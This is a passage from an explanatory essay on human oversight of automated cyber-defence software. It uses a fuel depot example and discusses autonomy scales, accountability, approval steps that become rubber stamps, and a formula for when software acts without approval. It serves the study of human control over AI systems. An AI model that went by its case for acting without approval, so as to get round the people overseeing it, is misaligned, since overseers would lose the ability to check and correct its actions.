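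Salmond and colleagues describe the problem but leave most of the solution to future work, so there is no evidence yet that such arrangements improve anyone's decisions. Their approach would help most against slow attacks, where someone might have seven hours to study what a machine has done and redirect it. With only nine minutes, that person would have to rely on an understanding formed beforehand. They also observe that defensive teams rarely find a network configured as intended. Both the officer and the machine may therefore have a wrong picture of the depot before the attack starts.

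### Six levels of autonomy and what one number hides

Each of these proposals requires buyers to know what their software can do alone, but marketing makes that difficult. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) warns in *Cybersecurity AI* that companies sell automated tools as autonomous ones, and that customers may then reduce human oversight when they need it most. If the depot bought an "autonomous" defence and cancelled the night shift, nobody would be on duty to take over when the software encountered an upgrade it didn't recognise.

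His main example is XBOW, an AI system that looks for security flaws and topped a leaderboard for reporting them. Its makers described it as needing no human input, but their security team had reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | Nothing; a person works without any software, which is impossible in practice |
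| 1 | Manual tools | Carries out commands, while a person makes every decision |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Uses a language model to suggest a plan that a person carries out |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Plans, looks for flaws and exploits them in well-defined cases; people handle the unusual ones |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | Does all of this and also proposes or applies fixes, with human oversight |
| 5 | Autonomous | Handles every task in all conditions without people; no such system exists |

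In 2025 he placed the leading "autonomous" tools at levels 3 and 4. His own company is developing a rival to XBOW that aims for level 4, so he has an interest in the comparison. His warning is still sound, because a buyer can check it by asking where people intervene.

Mayoral-Vilches holds that a system cannot be at Level 5, the top of the scale, if a person can veto it at any point. A depot would therefore have to give up its off switch to reach Level 5, however capable its software, and giving up the switch would be foolish.

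A more serious objection is that a single number mixes up different abilities. The scale assigns levels according to whether a system can plan, scan for flaws, exploit them and apply countermeasures, which suits tools that test a network's security. A product that isolates infected computers on its own would count only as applying countermeasures, and no level covers that ability alone. The scale also omits recognising an attack in progress and understanding its effect on the mission.

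Two systems at the depot could take over different parts of the officer's work. One reads every log, reconstructs the attack and works out which fuel orders are at risk, but cannot change the network. It takes over most of the situation awareness and leaves the decision to the officer. The other takes over the decision by cutting off any server that changes too many files, without analysing the attack. If each system were given a single autonomy rating, the officer would learn little from it about which tasks remain.

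Autonomy scales do not always show which decisions people keep. Ko's four phases begin with bringing data together so that people know what is happening, then move to automatic responses. Ko also describes autonomy as a partnership in which people choose the strategy and machines carry it out. A system whose strategy is chosen by people could therefore be fully autonomous for Ko but fall short of level 5 for Mayoral-Vilches. In *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), the six levels overlap with three ways of working with AI. Level 4 covers both a partner that leaves the final call to a person and an agent that operates independently, which is the difference the duty officer most needs to know about.

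The depot could instead describe each function and action separately. For the fuel-order server, the machine might be allowed to detect attacks on its own, but have to explain them with evidence, ask before disconnecting the server, and never wipe it. This description is longer than "level 4", but harder to misread as permission for unrelated actions, such as cancelling the night shift.

### Accountability

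Supporters of human approval can point out that nobody can question or discipline a program. Salmond and colleagues stress that commanders have to answer to the law and to their government. If an officer approved cutting off the fuel orders, investigators can ask what the officer knew and whether the decision was reasonable. The prospect of being investigated also gives the officer a reason to be careful.

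Supporters of letting machines decide can reply that an officer with thirty seconds and a one-line summary is blamed for a decision he or she doesn't control. It would be fairer to hold responsible whoever gave the machine its authority, since that person had time to think. Haack and colleagues propose recording how much authority a supervisor has delegated, and giving the software agent its own digital identity so that investigators can tell its actions from the supervisor's.

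The reply is convincing if the person who set the limits can be identified and knew both the software's error rate and what depended on the server. When a vendor sets the threshold, the depot's commander may meet neither condition. Approval at the time, despite its faults, may then be the only point at which someone who knows about the convoy takes responsibility.

### Approval in name only

The Cipher Brief's essay questions the role of the person in the loop, since there is little point in using the machine if the person repeats its work, and little point in having the person if they don't. People also tend to stop checking a machine that is usually reliable, so an approval step can become a habit of clicking "yes" that delays every response without preventing mistakes.

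A person can often check a machine's work much more quickly than repeat it, particularly when the person knows something that the machine doesn't. For example, the duty officer can ask a technician whether an upgrade is under way without rereading the logs. The essay accepts that reviewers sometimes catch errors that AI is bad at recognising, and that their corrections can help to train it.

The rule for acting alone can take account of this. Let *d* be the share of wrong actions that the officer would catch. Waiting is then useful only to that extent, so the software should act without approval if

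*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *d* × *c*

An officer who approves everything has a *d* of zero, so waiting for that officer's approval is never worthwhile. In the slow-copying case, the left side was 0.375 and (1 − *p*) × *c* was 1, so asking the officer is worth the delay only if the officer would catch more than three in eight wrong actions.

The depot can measure *d* by occasionally sending the officer requests that its staff know are wrong. If the officer approves most of these, the depot could remove the approval step, but it may do better to give the officer more time, better evidence or a technician's telephone number. If nothing raises *d*, the depot should stop describing the arrangement as human control.

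### Loss of skill

Ko argues that training cannot keep up with the growth of software and malicious programs, and expects a few extremely skilled professionals with automated tools to replace large security-testing teams. On this view, handling routine alerts wastes these experts' time. Slankamenac would likewise hand near-identical phishing reports to machines, leaving analysts more time for cases that need judgement.

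But today's experts presumably learned a good deal from routine alerts. An analyst who has closed a thousand harmless ones knows what an ordinary night at the depot looks like, and can sense that something is wrong before being able to explain it. If software closes them all, it is unclear where the next generation of experts will come from. Experts will still be needed to set the limits, investigate the hard cases and notice when the software has gone wrong. For much the same reason, Slankamenac does not expect teams to get smaller.

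Neither side has much direct evidence from cyber defence, and the damage could take years to appear because the remaining experts learned their trade before the software arrived. Practice is an easy precaution. The NCSC advises organisations to rehearse their response to incidents. The depot could run some of those rehearsals with the automatic defence switched off, and have junior analysts work through a sample of old alerts before seeing what the software decided. This would take up some of the time that automation saves, so managers will be tempted to cut it in any year when nothing has gone wrong.
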